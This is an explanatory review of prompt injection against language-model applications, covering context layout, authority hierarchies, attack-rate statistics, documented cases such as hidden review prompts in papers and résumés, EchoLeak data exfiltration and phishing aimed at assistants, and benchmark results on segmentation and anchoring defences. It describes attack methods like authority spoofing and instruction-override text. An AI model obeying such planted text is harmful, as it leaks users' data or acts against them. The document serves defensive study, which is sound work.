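# Cross-context hijacking of language-model applications, and whether segmenting the context or anchoring the prompt prevents it

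## How an application builds a model's context, and what counts as an override

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation. Email assistants, customer-service chatbots and coding tools are programs that collect text from several places, join it into a single input, pass it to such a model and act on the output. Cross-context hijacking is a loose name for failures in which text from one place displaces instructions from another. For example, an assistant reads a web page for its user and ends up doing what the page's author wanted. Developers try to prevent this by marking or separating the parts of the input by source (context segmentation), or by strengthening, moving or repeating the instructions the model should follow (prompt anchoring).

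### One email, one sequence of tokens

Suppose a company runs an assistant that summarises email. Its developer has written standing instructions, called the system prompt, to summarise in two sentences and send nothing without the user's approval. A user, Priya, asks for a summary of the latest message from Dana in facilities. Dana writes that the kitchen will close on Friday for repairs, and ends by asking everyone to reply with the word "confirmed". This is an ordinary request to colleagues, not an attack, and a good summary would mention it.

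The application has to put all of this in the model's context window, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next piece of output. The window holds tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. OpenAI (2025) documents one layout in full in *OpenAI Harmony Response Format*, a guide for developers who run its gpt-oss models themselves. Special tokens mark where each message starts, where its header ends and its content begins, and where the message ends. The header names one of five roles: system (basic settings such as the current date), developer (what most people call the system prompt), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (results from a program that the model has called). This name is a role label, which the application inserts to show where a stretch of text comes from.

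For Priya's request, the model receives a single string. It starts with the settings, followed by a developer label with the two-sentence rule and the ban on sending, and then a user label with her request. After that come an assistant label with the model's call to the mail program and a tool label with the full text of Dana's email, including the word "confirmed". The string ends with an assistant label with nothing after it, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's worked example, a question about the weather in San Francisco, has the same structure.

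If Priya asks a follow-up question, the application sends the whole string again with her new message at the end, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A session's context therefore grows with every turn, although under the guide, developers should drop the model's earlier private reasoning once it has given a final answer. According to the *Model Spec*, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, ChatGPT truncates conversations that have become too long to process, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material (OpenAI, 2025). The user may not know which parts of the conversation remain in the context.

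A role label is also accurate only if the application assigns it correctly. If Priya had pasted Dana's email into her own message, the email would have arrived under the user label. The email is untrusted text, which here and below means text that the model should use as information but not obey. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in a dedicated block where one is available, or otherwise in a structured data format such as JSON. It warns that without this, it can be extremely difficult for the model to tell planted instructions from the developer's own.

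### How a model weighs what it reads

Attention is the calculation by which a model weights each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. For the token at position $i$, the model computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every token $j$ up to that point and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

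Here $q_i$ (the query) and $k_j$ (the key) are lists of $d$ numbers that the model computes from tokens $i$ and $j$ respectively, in a way it learned during training. A high score means roughly that token $j$ matters for what comes next at $i$. The model then mixes information from the earlier tokens in proportion to the weights. It repeats this in successive layers, each of which runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

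The attention weights always add up to one, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for the others. A 200-token system prompt makes up 10% of a 2,000-token context and 0.2% of a 100,000-token context. Models do not spread their attention evenly, so these shares do not predict how much influence the system prompt keeps, but every added token does add a term to the denominator. The formula also has no term for a token's source or permissions, so a role label can affect the result only through how the model has learned to interpret it.

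In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a review of 78 papers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the underlying weakness to the shared context. Conventional programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input, whereas a language-model agent (a model that can call tools and act on the results) keeps everything in one context with separators in between, so low-trust text can imitate high-trust text. They use the term "attention competition" for the effect, in which planted text draws weight away from the system prompt. This mechanism is plausible given the formula, but determining how much of the failure it accounts for requires measurements inside a model.

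### The intended order of authority

Model developers specify which instructions should take precedence. OpenAI ranks them in the *Model Spec* from fixed root rules down through system messages, developer messages and user messages to default guidelines. If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one applies. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default. Anthropic takes a similar approach in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) to what it calls conversational inputs, such as documents, search results and tool results. Its model, Claude, should treat instructions inside them as "information rather than as commands that must be heeded". If a shared email contains instructions, for example, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to act on what its user and developer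 want.

So in the example, the system prompt outranks Priya, and Priya outranks Dana's email. Training aims to make the model follow this order, but the software that assembles the context does not enforce it. OpenAI says in the same document that its production models do not yet fully follow it.

An override occurs when the model acts on text from one part of the context against instructions from a part that should have authority over it. An override can't be identified from the output alone. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) points out that text is put into the input so that it can influence the output. Dana's email should change the summary, for example by leading the assistant to report that Dana wants a confirmation. An override occurs if the assistant instead answers Priya with the single word "confirmed" or sends Dana a reply.

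A user's request can also give authority to instructions in a document or tool result. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instruction files in the project, even though those files reach the model as tool results. Similarly, if Priya had written "read Dana's message and send whatever reply she needs", the same reply to Dana would have followed Priya's instructions. This explains much of the difficulty in judging defences, because a rule that the model must never act on anything in a document would be simple to state but would break many of the tasks people want done.

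The order of authority fails in two ways. In one, an attacker plants text. Someone who knows that Priya uses the assistant could email her instructions addressed to the model, perhaps in white letters on a white background so that she never sees them. Microsoft lists the likely damage as theft of the user's data and actions the user never intended, carried out with the user's permissions.

In the other case, a long history removes or weakens the instructions without any attacker. After a day of work and several hundred emails, the ban on sending may have been truncated from the window, or it may still be there but have less effect on the model's behaviour. Drift is the usual word for a change in behaviour away from the instructions caused by accumulated context alone.

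An experiment with small, old models shows that text can displace a correct answer without being false, hostile or phrased as a command. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to complete a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport, and the models answered "tennis". The experimenters then put repeated copies of a true statement, that Nadal is not good at basketball, before the sentence. Two repetitions were enough to change the smallest version's answer to basketball; a medium version needed eight and a large one eleven. The added text contained no instruction, and current models are far larger, so these counts can't be applied to an email assistant today.

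### Names for the problem and for the defences

The programmer Simon Willison introduced the term prompt injection on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. (According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI that May as "command injection".) Willison (2022) discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that was itself an instruction to ignore the request and print something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction. Willison named the problem after SQL injection, a flaw in programs that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, which lets the visitor insert their own commands. Passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately is a good remedy. Willison hoped that language models would get an equivalent, but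 in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture used at the time.

That first post includes crude versions of both kinds of defence. Goodside tried prompt anchoring by adding a warning to his instructions that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, but GPT-3 followed the planted directions anyway. He then proposed context segmentation, wrapping the text in quotation marks as structured data. This looked better until Brian Mastenbrook found an input that seemed to get past it. These are single examples on a model from 2022, so they show that each defence can fail but not how often.

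"Cross-context hijacking", "context segmentation" and "prompt anchoring" have no standard definitions, and searching the research literature for them turns up little, or work on something else. When there is an attacker, the established term is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in untrusted text that an application will later give to a model. Vassilev lists it among the main classes of attack on generative AI when presenting the 2025 edition of a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute. Microsoft has also called it "cross-domain prompt injection", and its security teams write "cross-prompt injection attack" or XPIA, an abbreviation Willison found to be rare outside the company.

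The meaning of "context hijacking" is less settled. Li and colleagues use the term for the Nadal effect, which involves true statements and no planted instruction. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, uses it as a keyword for a much wider set of weaknesses in systems that pass text from one stage to the next. *"Disregard that!" attacks*, an essay for general readers, uses the phrase "context window takeover".

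Among the defences, context segmentation covers any method that marks, represents or processes parts of the context differently according to their source. Role labels are the basic form. The best-known addition is spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that puts random delimiters around the untrusted text, inserts a marker throughout it, or encodes it so that it looks unlike everything else. (*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, by Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), uses a similar phrase, "context partition", for a component of an attack, not a defence.) Prompt anchoring covers any method that restates, repositions or strengthens the governing instructions. The application can repeat the task after the untrusted text (sandwiching) or restate instructions during a session (reminders), and the developer can word the original instructions more defensively (a hardened system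 prompt). The two families overlap in practice. For example, spotlighting changes the document and also adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to obey the marked text.

Indirect prompt injection, where the user is the victim, differs from jailbreaking, where the user tries to make a model break its safety rules. Someone might, for example, argue a chatbot into giving advice that its maker has forbidden. Willison (2024) objected that people keep confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, preserved in the note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application has joined trusted text with untrusted text. A customer who talks a shop's chatbot out of following the shop's instructions is an intermediate case. Microsoft calls this direct prompt injection, and Nakibly (2025), writing for the company, separates "user prompt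 injection" from the cross-prompt kind. It works similarly to indirect injection, and some experiments test both, but the attacker is the person typing and no third party's document is involved.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It can be hard to decide what counts as success. In a pilot study on ten commercial applications, Liu and colleagues used trivial goals, such as making the application print a greeting or name the capital of the USA. Two chatbots gave the answers, but the researchers did not regard this as a real success because chatbots are meant to answer questions. A coding assistant returned web-page code containing the greeting, which they considered weak evidence. The denominator also varies. The 86.1% they report for their own, stronger attack is a share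 of applications (31 out of 36) rather than of attempts.

A static attack is written in advance, without regard to the defence, whereas the tester repeatedly revises an adaptive attack in response to how the defended system behaves. A low success rate for static attacks shows that the defence stops those particular texts. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed generate attacks by automated search, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on fixed templates. They warn of a "false sense of security".

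Success rates also mean little without a measure of utility, which is how well the defended model still does its legitimate work. An assistant that refuses to open email has an attack success rate of zero, but it can't do tasks that require reading email. Testers therefore also count how many ordinary tasks the model completes with and without the defence, and some record the extra time and tokens. The choice of tasks can make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks contain only tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely, so a defence that suppresses everything in the retrieved text loses no utility. They built a benchmark, AgentPI, of tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay, and some of those that restrict the agent's actions cost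 up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

Then there is chance. A model's output varies from run to run, so a success rate is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. For an observed rate $p$ over $n$ independent trials, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 trials and a measured rate of 50%, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The margin is largest at 50% and falls to about 6 points at a rate of 10%. Halving it takes four times as many trials. The margin is wider when comparing two rates. If an attack succeeds 50 times in 100 without a defence and 40 times in 100 with it, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, so the defence may have had no effect.

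The simple formula breaks down near zero. After no successes in 100 trials, it gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, a corrected version that Schwarz uses, allows for a true rate of up to about 4% in that case. For the 31 applications out of 36, it runs from about 71% to 94%. Both formulas assume independent trials, but running one attack text on one task a hundred times provides less information than running a hundred different texts on different tasks.

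Even a small, reliably measured success rate may be too high. If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one success.

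## Hidden instructions in papers, résumés and email

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, an archive where scientists often post manuscripts before a journal or conference has accepted them. Some peer reviewers now ask a chatbot to review the manuscript, and the researchers had hidden requests for a favourable review in white letters or a microscopic font. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten contained a short command to review the paper favourably, and three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance. Two combined these, and three contained an outline for the whole review, including the trivial weaknesses it should mention.

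The true number is probably higher. Lin could find only papers whose public versions still contained the hidden instructions, and an author can add them to the copy submitted to a conference and remove them before posting the paper. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers or in published papers.

One author planned to withdraw the manuscript, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defense because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, and these hidden texts all asked for praise. Still, the wording was nearly identical in many papers, which suggests that some authors copied it from each other without much thought.

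It's less clear how often this changed a real review. Lin cites experiments by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised a model's scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own informal test, though, the hidden text had no effect when the user asked for negative or critical comments. Elsevier forbids reviewers from having a model read the manuscript, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it. The AI conference AAAI now gives every submission an AI-generated review, without a score, alongside the human ones.

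### Résumés, and a test of 24 ways to protect a hiring tool

Some job applicants also hide instructions in their résumés. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Akdemir and Levy from the job site Indeed, prints examples from real résumés. All of them were in tiny white type, and many used phrases that circulate online. An applicant may not know about the text, since a third-party résumé tool could have added it.

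Their experiment used an application that compares a résumé with an employer's list of criteria and gives each criterion a label from 0 to 4, where 0 means the résumé contains no evidence. They tried ten injections on five OpenAI models, using 24 combinations of prompt and response format (twelve ways of arranging and wording the prompt, each with two formats), for 1,200 experiments in total. In each experiment, the model labelled the same 50 pairs of job and applicant, covering 485 criteria, with and without the injection. An attack counted as a success if the share of zeros fell by a statistically significant amount. Because this test covers the whole batch, an attack that fooled the model on a few résumés could still count as a failure.

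Across all arrangements, attacks succeeded in 0.8% of experiments on o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, compared with 9.6% on gpt-4.1 and 52.1% on the smaller gpt-4.1-mini.

The arrangement of the prompt also affected how often attacks succeeded. With the résumé in a tool message and no protection, they succeeded in 54% of experiments. Tagging the résumé as untrusted lowered this to 48%, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 experiments per arrangement. Adding a warning that tool messages are only information lowered the rate to 40%, and a warning that also covered the tags lowered it to 30%. With a warning that this particular candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation, the rate was 22%. Moving that warning to directly before and after the résumé lowered it to 12%, and the same arrangement in a user message gave 4%. Most of the improvement came from the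 warnings and their placement.

Akdemir and Levy were surprised to find that they could give the blunt warning for every résumé, honest or not, with no apparent downside, except that o4-mini sometimes refused to produce any output. But they mainly tracked the share of zeros and left the effect on overall label quality for later work, so it is unclear whether a model that has been told applicants are cheating gives honest ones lower ratings.

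They also report that, with the best arrangement for each model, none of the ten injections worked except on the smallest model, gpt-4.1-nano, where two did. But zero successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%, and they picked the best of 24 arrangements after seeing the results. The attacks were all static and in English.

Some injections succeeded much more often than others. One claiming that the company's chief executive had already chosen the candidate succeeded in 46.7% of experiments, compared with 16.7% for a plain command to ignore the instructions and 8.3% for an appeal on behalf of the candidate's charity.

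### EchoLeak and the phishing emails of 2026

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a more serious outcome than an undeserved interview: it exposed confidential company data. Copilot answers questions by searching an employee's email and files and putting what it finds into the model's context. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email that Copilot would later retrieve while answering an unrelated question. The text of the email led the model to take sensitive material from elsewhere in its context and put it into the address of an image. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything.

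Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public material but did not reproduce it. The attack got past three protections. A classifier that looks for injected instructions missed the email because the email read like an ordinary business request to the recipient. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers did not cover every way of writing a link. The third protection limited which sites the software could load images from, but one of the permitted Microsoft services would forward the request.

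Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. The public record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists no exploitation. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The scores differ mainly because the two disagree about whether the damage extends beyond Copilot.

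Reddy and Gujral report that, as a fix, Copilot now strips embedded images and the type of link involved from incoming external content. This closes the route the data left by, but doesn't stop the model from following instructions in an email. The fix fits the approach Microsoft described in July 2025, which assumes that some injections will get through and tries to design products so that those injections do no harm. Microsoft blocks known leak routes outright because a fixed rule can guarantee that a particular route stays closed, whereas a classifier can only make an attack less likely.

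Reddy and Gujral also argue that a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text could have stopped EchoLeak. They propose putting tags around external content and instructing the model to treat that content as having no authority. They did not test this, and the résumé experiments suggest that such tags are a much weaker barrier than "hard separation" implies.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak in a crime, but by October 2026 criminals were putting instructions for AI assistants in ordinary phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Each email gave the recipient a password-protected attachment and the password. Hidden text addressed to the assistant could lead it to describe the email as legitimate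 or urgent when summarising the inbox. If the recipient had overlooked the email, the summary might send them back to it.

Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text instructed the assistant to add a false "priority action" about changed payment details. Barracuda did not give the size of the campaign, and Mascellino does not report whether any assistant followed the instruction. The email shows what attackers think is worth trying. Barracuda's recommendations include stripping invisible text before it reaches a model and requiring human approval for payments.

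### The sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

Hidden text does not have to look like a command. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving an algebra quiz to two assistants, Claude and Codex, and asking each for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical, but its text layer, which software can extract but a person looking at the page can't see, had extra material. This included a sixth algebra problem, a request that the AI identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a line from *The Shining*.

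Both assistants left out the line from the film, ignored the signature request and did not identify themselves, but both solved the sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex solved it even though it had written that "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions".

The test ran each model only once on each version of the quiz, so it can't give a failure rate. It is also debatable whether this was an override, because the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and both assistants disclosed where the problem came from. Howard thinks the user authorised work on the quiz, not on every string that software could extract from the file. The assistants recognised text that looked like instructions to an AI, but let through text that looked like more homework. A defence that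 only looks for commands would also have missed the homework-like text.

### LongPIBench: attacks in documents of realistic length

A manuscript or a long email thread runs to thousands of tokens, while most tests of prompt injection have used tens or hundreds. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested longer documents (this is a different Liu from the one behind the 2023 study of commercial applications). Their benchmark has four tasks, each with a default goal for the attacker:

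- Paper review: the model lists strengths and weaknesses and gives a score from 1 to 9. The attacker wants an 8 or a 9.
- Résumé screening: the model decides whether a candidate is qualified. The attacker wants a yes.
- Email summary: the model summarises a thread and drafts a reply. The attacker wants a particular link in the summary.
- Code review: the model comments on a proposed change to a program. The attacker wants it approved.

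For each task, GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents in stages. The real data are 100 papers that the ICLR 2024 conference rejected, résumés from a careers site, code changes from GitHub and emails from the energy company Enron.

Six of the attacks are handwritten. The simplest states what the attacker wants. Three others add something in front of that statement: a line break, a false notice that the task is finished, or a command to ignore earlier instructions. The fifth combines these tricks. Liu and colleagues introduced the sixth, which they call authority spoofing. It claims to come from someone in charge, such as the conference organisers or a hiring manager. Two further attacks are automated and use access to the model's internals to search for effective wording.

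The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on the synthetic documents with no defence. The first number in each cell is for the simplest attack and the second is for authority spoofing.

| Model | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 21 / 70 | 34 / 87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88 / 96 | 93 / 98 | 42 / 83 | 57 / 91 |
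| Apertus-8B | 77 / 92 | 85 / 95 | 32 / 76 | 45 / 87 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 81 / 94 | 89 / 97 | 36 / 79 | 49 / 89 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 79 / 93 | 87 / 96 | 34 / 77 | 47 / 88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 / 100 | 58 / 100 | 91 / 97 | 75 / 94 |
| GPT-4o | 48 / 82 | 12 / 76 | 1 / 69 | 27 / 89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59 / 79 | 18 / 98 | 0 / 68 | 30 / 86 |
| *No attack (range)* | 1–4 | 5–8 | 0–3 | 9–27 |

GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes with no attack (last row) and 27% with the simplest attack, so that attack did not raise the approval rate.

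Authority spoofing did at least as well as the simplest attack in every case, and the gap was largest on the two GPT models. They mostly ignored a bare instruction in an email, but put the attacker's link in the summary more than two thirds of the time when the request seemed to come from an administrator. The example of Indeed's chief executive shows the same pattern. Spoofing also makes an override slightly harder to define, because the spoofed message to the paper reviewer includes false claims about the paper's merits as well as an instruction. Part of the effect may come from the model treating those claims as true.

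On Llama-3.1-8B, the automated attacks did little better than authority spoofing. Wording tailored to each document reached 81% on email and 92% on code, compared with 70% and 87% for authority spoofing, but with 100 documents per task, those differences are within the margin of error. The reusable version of the automated attack matched authority spoofing. An attacker without access to the model is therefore at little disadvantage, at least when the model is small and undefended.

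Results on the real documents were similar, except that authority spoofing succeeded on only 42% of the résumés, compared with every paper, email thread and code change. Changing the layout of the synthetic documents made little difference. A single planted text could also produce three intended results at once, for example a high score, only minor criticisms and no listed weaknesses. It did so in 90% of paper reviews and 48% of email summaries.

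### What length does to the defences

The simple defences had already done very little on three older benchmarks with short inputs. Attacks succeeded in 67%, 61% and 28% of cases without a defence, and in 63%, 60% and 28% with delimiters. Warning the model about planted instructions or repeating the task (sandwiching) produced similar rates. Meta SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training against injection, seemed to solve the problem, with rates of 0%, 1% and 0%.

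On LongPIBench's synthetic data, attacks on Meta SecAlign 8B succeeded 100% of the time for paper reviews and résumés, 71% for code and 40% for email. On the real résumés, they succeeded 100% of the time, but only 42% of the time against the model with no defence.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the tasks also differ and the attacks may too. Liu and colleagues write that they used the combined attack on all four benchmarks, but their LongPIBench averages exactly match the averages of their authority-spoofing results. So some of Meta SecAlign's fall could come from a more persuasive attack.

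A more controlled experiment kept the attack and the model fixed and varied only how much of the paper the model read. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Abstract only | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 93 | 100 |
| Warning | 93 | 90 | 100 |
| Delimiters | 91 | 91 | 100 |
| Sandwiching | 90 | 93 | 100 |
| SecInfer | 92 | 93 | 100 |
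| PromptLocate | 13 | 19 | 56 |
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 0 | 2 | 100 |

(The last column comes from the main paper-review results. In the length experiment, Liu and colleagues print lower numbers for the full paper, such as 78% for Meta SecAlign, but these are averages over all four tasks. The rates rise with length either way.)

Longer text seems to weaken the defences that work on short text. Attack success rises from 13% to 56% against PromptLocate, which tries to find the planted passage and cut it out, and from 0% to 100% against Meta SecAlign. The delimiters, the warning and sandwiching already fail on an abstract of perhaps a few hundred tokens, so longer text could not make them much worse.

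SecInfer, which spends extra computation on each answer, held attacks to 1% or less on the three short benchmarks, but here it fails even when given only the abstract. Length can't be the reason, so the cause must be the task or the attack. For Meta SecAlign, the experiment suggests that length is the cause, since it resisted the same attack when the paper was short.

The reason length should matter is unknown. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long document may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or that the positions of the planted text and the trusted instructions may change their relative influence, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

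They tested whether it matters where in the document the planted text appears, with no defence in place. In code review, authority spoofing succeeded 53% of the time on the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% at the end. For email the rates were 62%, 71% and 70%, a difference that could be chance. Paper review rose from 92% to 100%, and résumés were at 100% throughout. Planted text therefore tends to work better later in the document, but the effect is large only in code review, and even there an attacker who can only reach the first line succeeds about half the time.

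### Why cutting documents into pieces did not save the detectors

A developer could instead try to detect planted text and refuse the document. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors, and most of them either raised far too many false alarms or missed far too many attacks. Two flagged every harmless document, and two others flagged nothing at all, even the attacks. PIShield raised no false alarms, but it missed 13% of the attacks in code and 85% of those in email. Attention Tracker, which looks at the model's attention weights, was perhaps the most balanced. It missed at most 21% of attacks but flagged between 23% and 43% of harmless documents, a rate that would be hard for a company screening résumés to accept.

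A detector may miss planted text because it is a tiny part of a long document. One remedy is to cut the document into pieces, check each one, and reject the whole document if the detector flags any piece. With smaller pieces, the detectors missed fewer attacks but raised many more false alarms, and no piece size gave a good balance between the two.

Some increase in false alarms is almost inevitable. If a detector wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability $f$, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags a document of $n$ pieces with probability

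$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A 1% error rate per piece becomes 18% for a document of 20 pieces, and a 5% error rate becomes 64%. To be useful on long documents, a detector would need a far lower error rate per piece than on a short message.

### How far this applies to larger models

The main weakness of LongPIBench is its choice of models. Six of the eight are open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, whereas many commercial assistants run on much larger ones. Liu and colleagues tested the defences only on Llama-3.1-8B and its Meta SecAlign variant, and they note that their results may not hold for the stronger 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign. The defence table also seems to contain an error, because its success rates for Llama without a defence match those of Qwen3-8B in the attack table. Judged against Llama's own rates, Meta SecAlign lowered attack success on code from 87% to 71%, not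 from 94% as the defence table implies.

Larger models are also vulnerable when undefended. Averaged over the four tasks, authority spoofing succeeded about 79% of the time on GPT-4o and 83% on GPT-4.1. On the much newer GPT-5.6, the rate was 61%, compared with 8% when there was no attack. That is an improvement, but the rate is still too high for a company to let such a model screen applicants unsupervised.

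Other tests are more encouraging. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the open web. One was a fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested the page on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them, including versions of Llama and Gemini, made the payment. The other was an imitation of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that called it the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rated the imitation as legitimate when they had no trusted reference to compare it with, but no model made that mistake when given the real site.

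Four in 26 is a share of models, so it can't be compared directly with LongPIBench's share of documents. The attacks also required different actions. Paying a stranger is unusual in a coding task, which gives a model good reason not to do it. A high score is a normal part of a paper review, and the planted text only has to change the number. This may be why fairly capable models still fail on LongPIBench, though nobody has tested it directly. It is also unknown whether a defence like Meta SecAlign would still work on long documents with a model the size of GPT-5.6.

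## Why role labels do not hold: experiments that read the model's internal state

In the résumé experiments, a tool label alone did not stop the injections, although it is supposed to mark text as information rather than instructions. This may be because the label leaves only a weak trace in the model's internal state, or because the trace is clear but has little effect on what the model does next. More prominent labels should help if the trace is weak, but may achieve little if it is already clear.

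### When the system message and the user disagree

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested role labels without any attacker. Each prompt gave a model a writing task, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and two constraints that no answer could satisfy together, one in the system message and one in the user message. For example, the system message asked for at least ten sentences and the user message for fewer than five. The six pairs of constraints covered language, capital letters, length and keywords. Each pair was also tested with the constraints swapped between the two messages, so 100 tasks produced 1,200 prompts. A program could check which constraint an answer satisfied.

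The six models, all from 2024, satisfied a constraint 75% to 91% of the time when it was given alone. When constraints conflicted, they followed the one in the system message between 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time on average. The larger GPT-4o averaged 40.8%.

A model that ignored the labels completely would follow the system message in half of the answers that satisfy either constraint, because each constraint appears equally often in both messages. Qwen and the two Llama models fall so far below half that they probably followed the user message more often, although answers that satisfied neither constraint also lower their figures. All six models also had biases unrelated to the labels: when both constraints were in the user message, they tended to write in lowercase, write more than ten sentences and leave out the keywords.

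A simple form of prompt anchoring, adding a line to the system message that the model must always follow the constraint, raised obedience modestly, by 2 to 18 percentage points on the short prompts. GPT-4o reached 63.8%, the best result in the experiment. Geng and colleagues also tested stating explicitly which constraint should take priority, and this worked at least as well in the user message as in the system message.

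These were formatting rules in single exchanges, and a blog post that is too short does little harm. But the rules were also simple, and the models usually followed them when nothing conflicted.

### The same sentence as an instruction and as data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, describe a case very like Dana's email. They set up Microsoft's Phi-3-medium as an email client and instructed it to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. One message, from a man named Daniel, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sent him a confirmation.

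To measure how common this is, they placed the same short question in two different positions. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and the question is what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear in a sentiment analysis, so if it does appear, the model has answered the question. The model gets each item twice, once with the question among its instructions and once with the question in the data. The separation score is

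$$\frac{\text{items answered as an instruction but not as data}}{\text{items answered as an instruction}}$$

A model that ignored the boundary would score about 0%, and a model that never answered questions in the data would score 100%.

Nine models scored between 13% (Phi-3-mini) and 73% (Gemma-2B) on 9,160 items. More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 21% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 57%, perhaps because a more capable model can more easily do both tasks at once.

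These scores probably make the problem look worse than it is, because the data was in the user message and chat models learn to answer users' questions. When the prompt explained which block was the task and which was only data, GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, so it could mostly tell them apart once it was given the rule. GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test items, which may have favoured it. With such prompts, the average score of the seven open models rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) raised it to 95.5%, but the models then answered the question only 50% of the time when it was a genuine instruction, down from 68%.

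### Recognising attacks without recognising roles

A model can also resist injections for the wrong reason. It may ignore a planted command because the command came from a web page, or because the wording resembles attacks in its training data. Of the two, only tracking the source would protect it against new kinds of attack.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. (This is not the Wang who reviewed 78 papers.) They wrote system prompts for chatbots in ten fields, such as finance and law. Each prompt ruled out some kind of specific advice, which the user then requested. A sentence lifting the restriction appeared either in the user's message, where the model should ignore it, or at the end of the system prompt, where it had the developer's authority.

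GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the developer. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on data modelled on OpenAI's method for teaching the order of authority. After that, it refused 99.8% of the time for the user and 99.2% for the developer, so it hardly distinguished between them. A model that had learned to track roles should have become more sensitive to where the sentence appeared, but this one became less sensitive. The extra refusals are defensible, though, since a system prompt that forbids something and then lifts the ban contradicts itself.

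### How a role probe works

A model's output alone doesn't show whether the model lacks information about a text's source or has it and doesn't use it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) therefore uses a linear probe to read the model's internal state.

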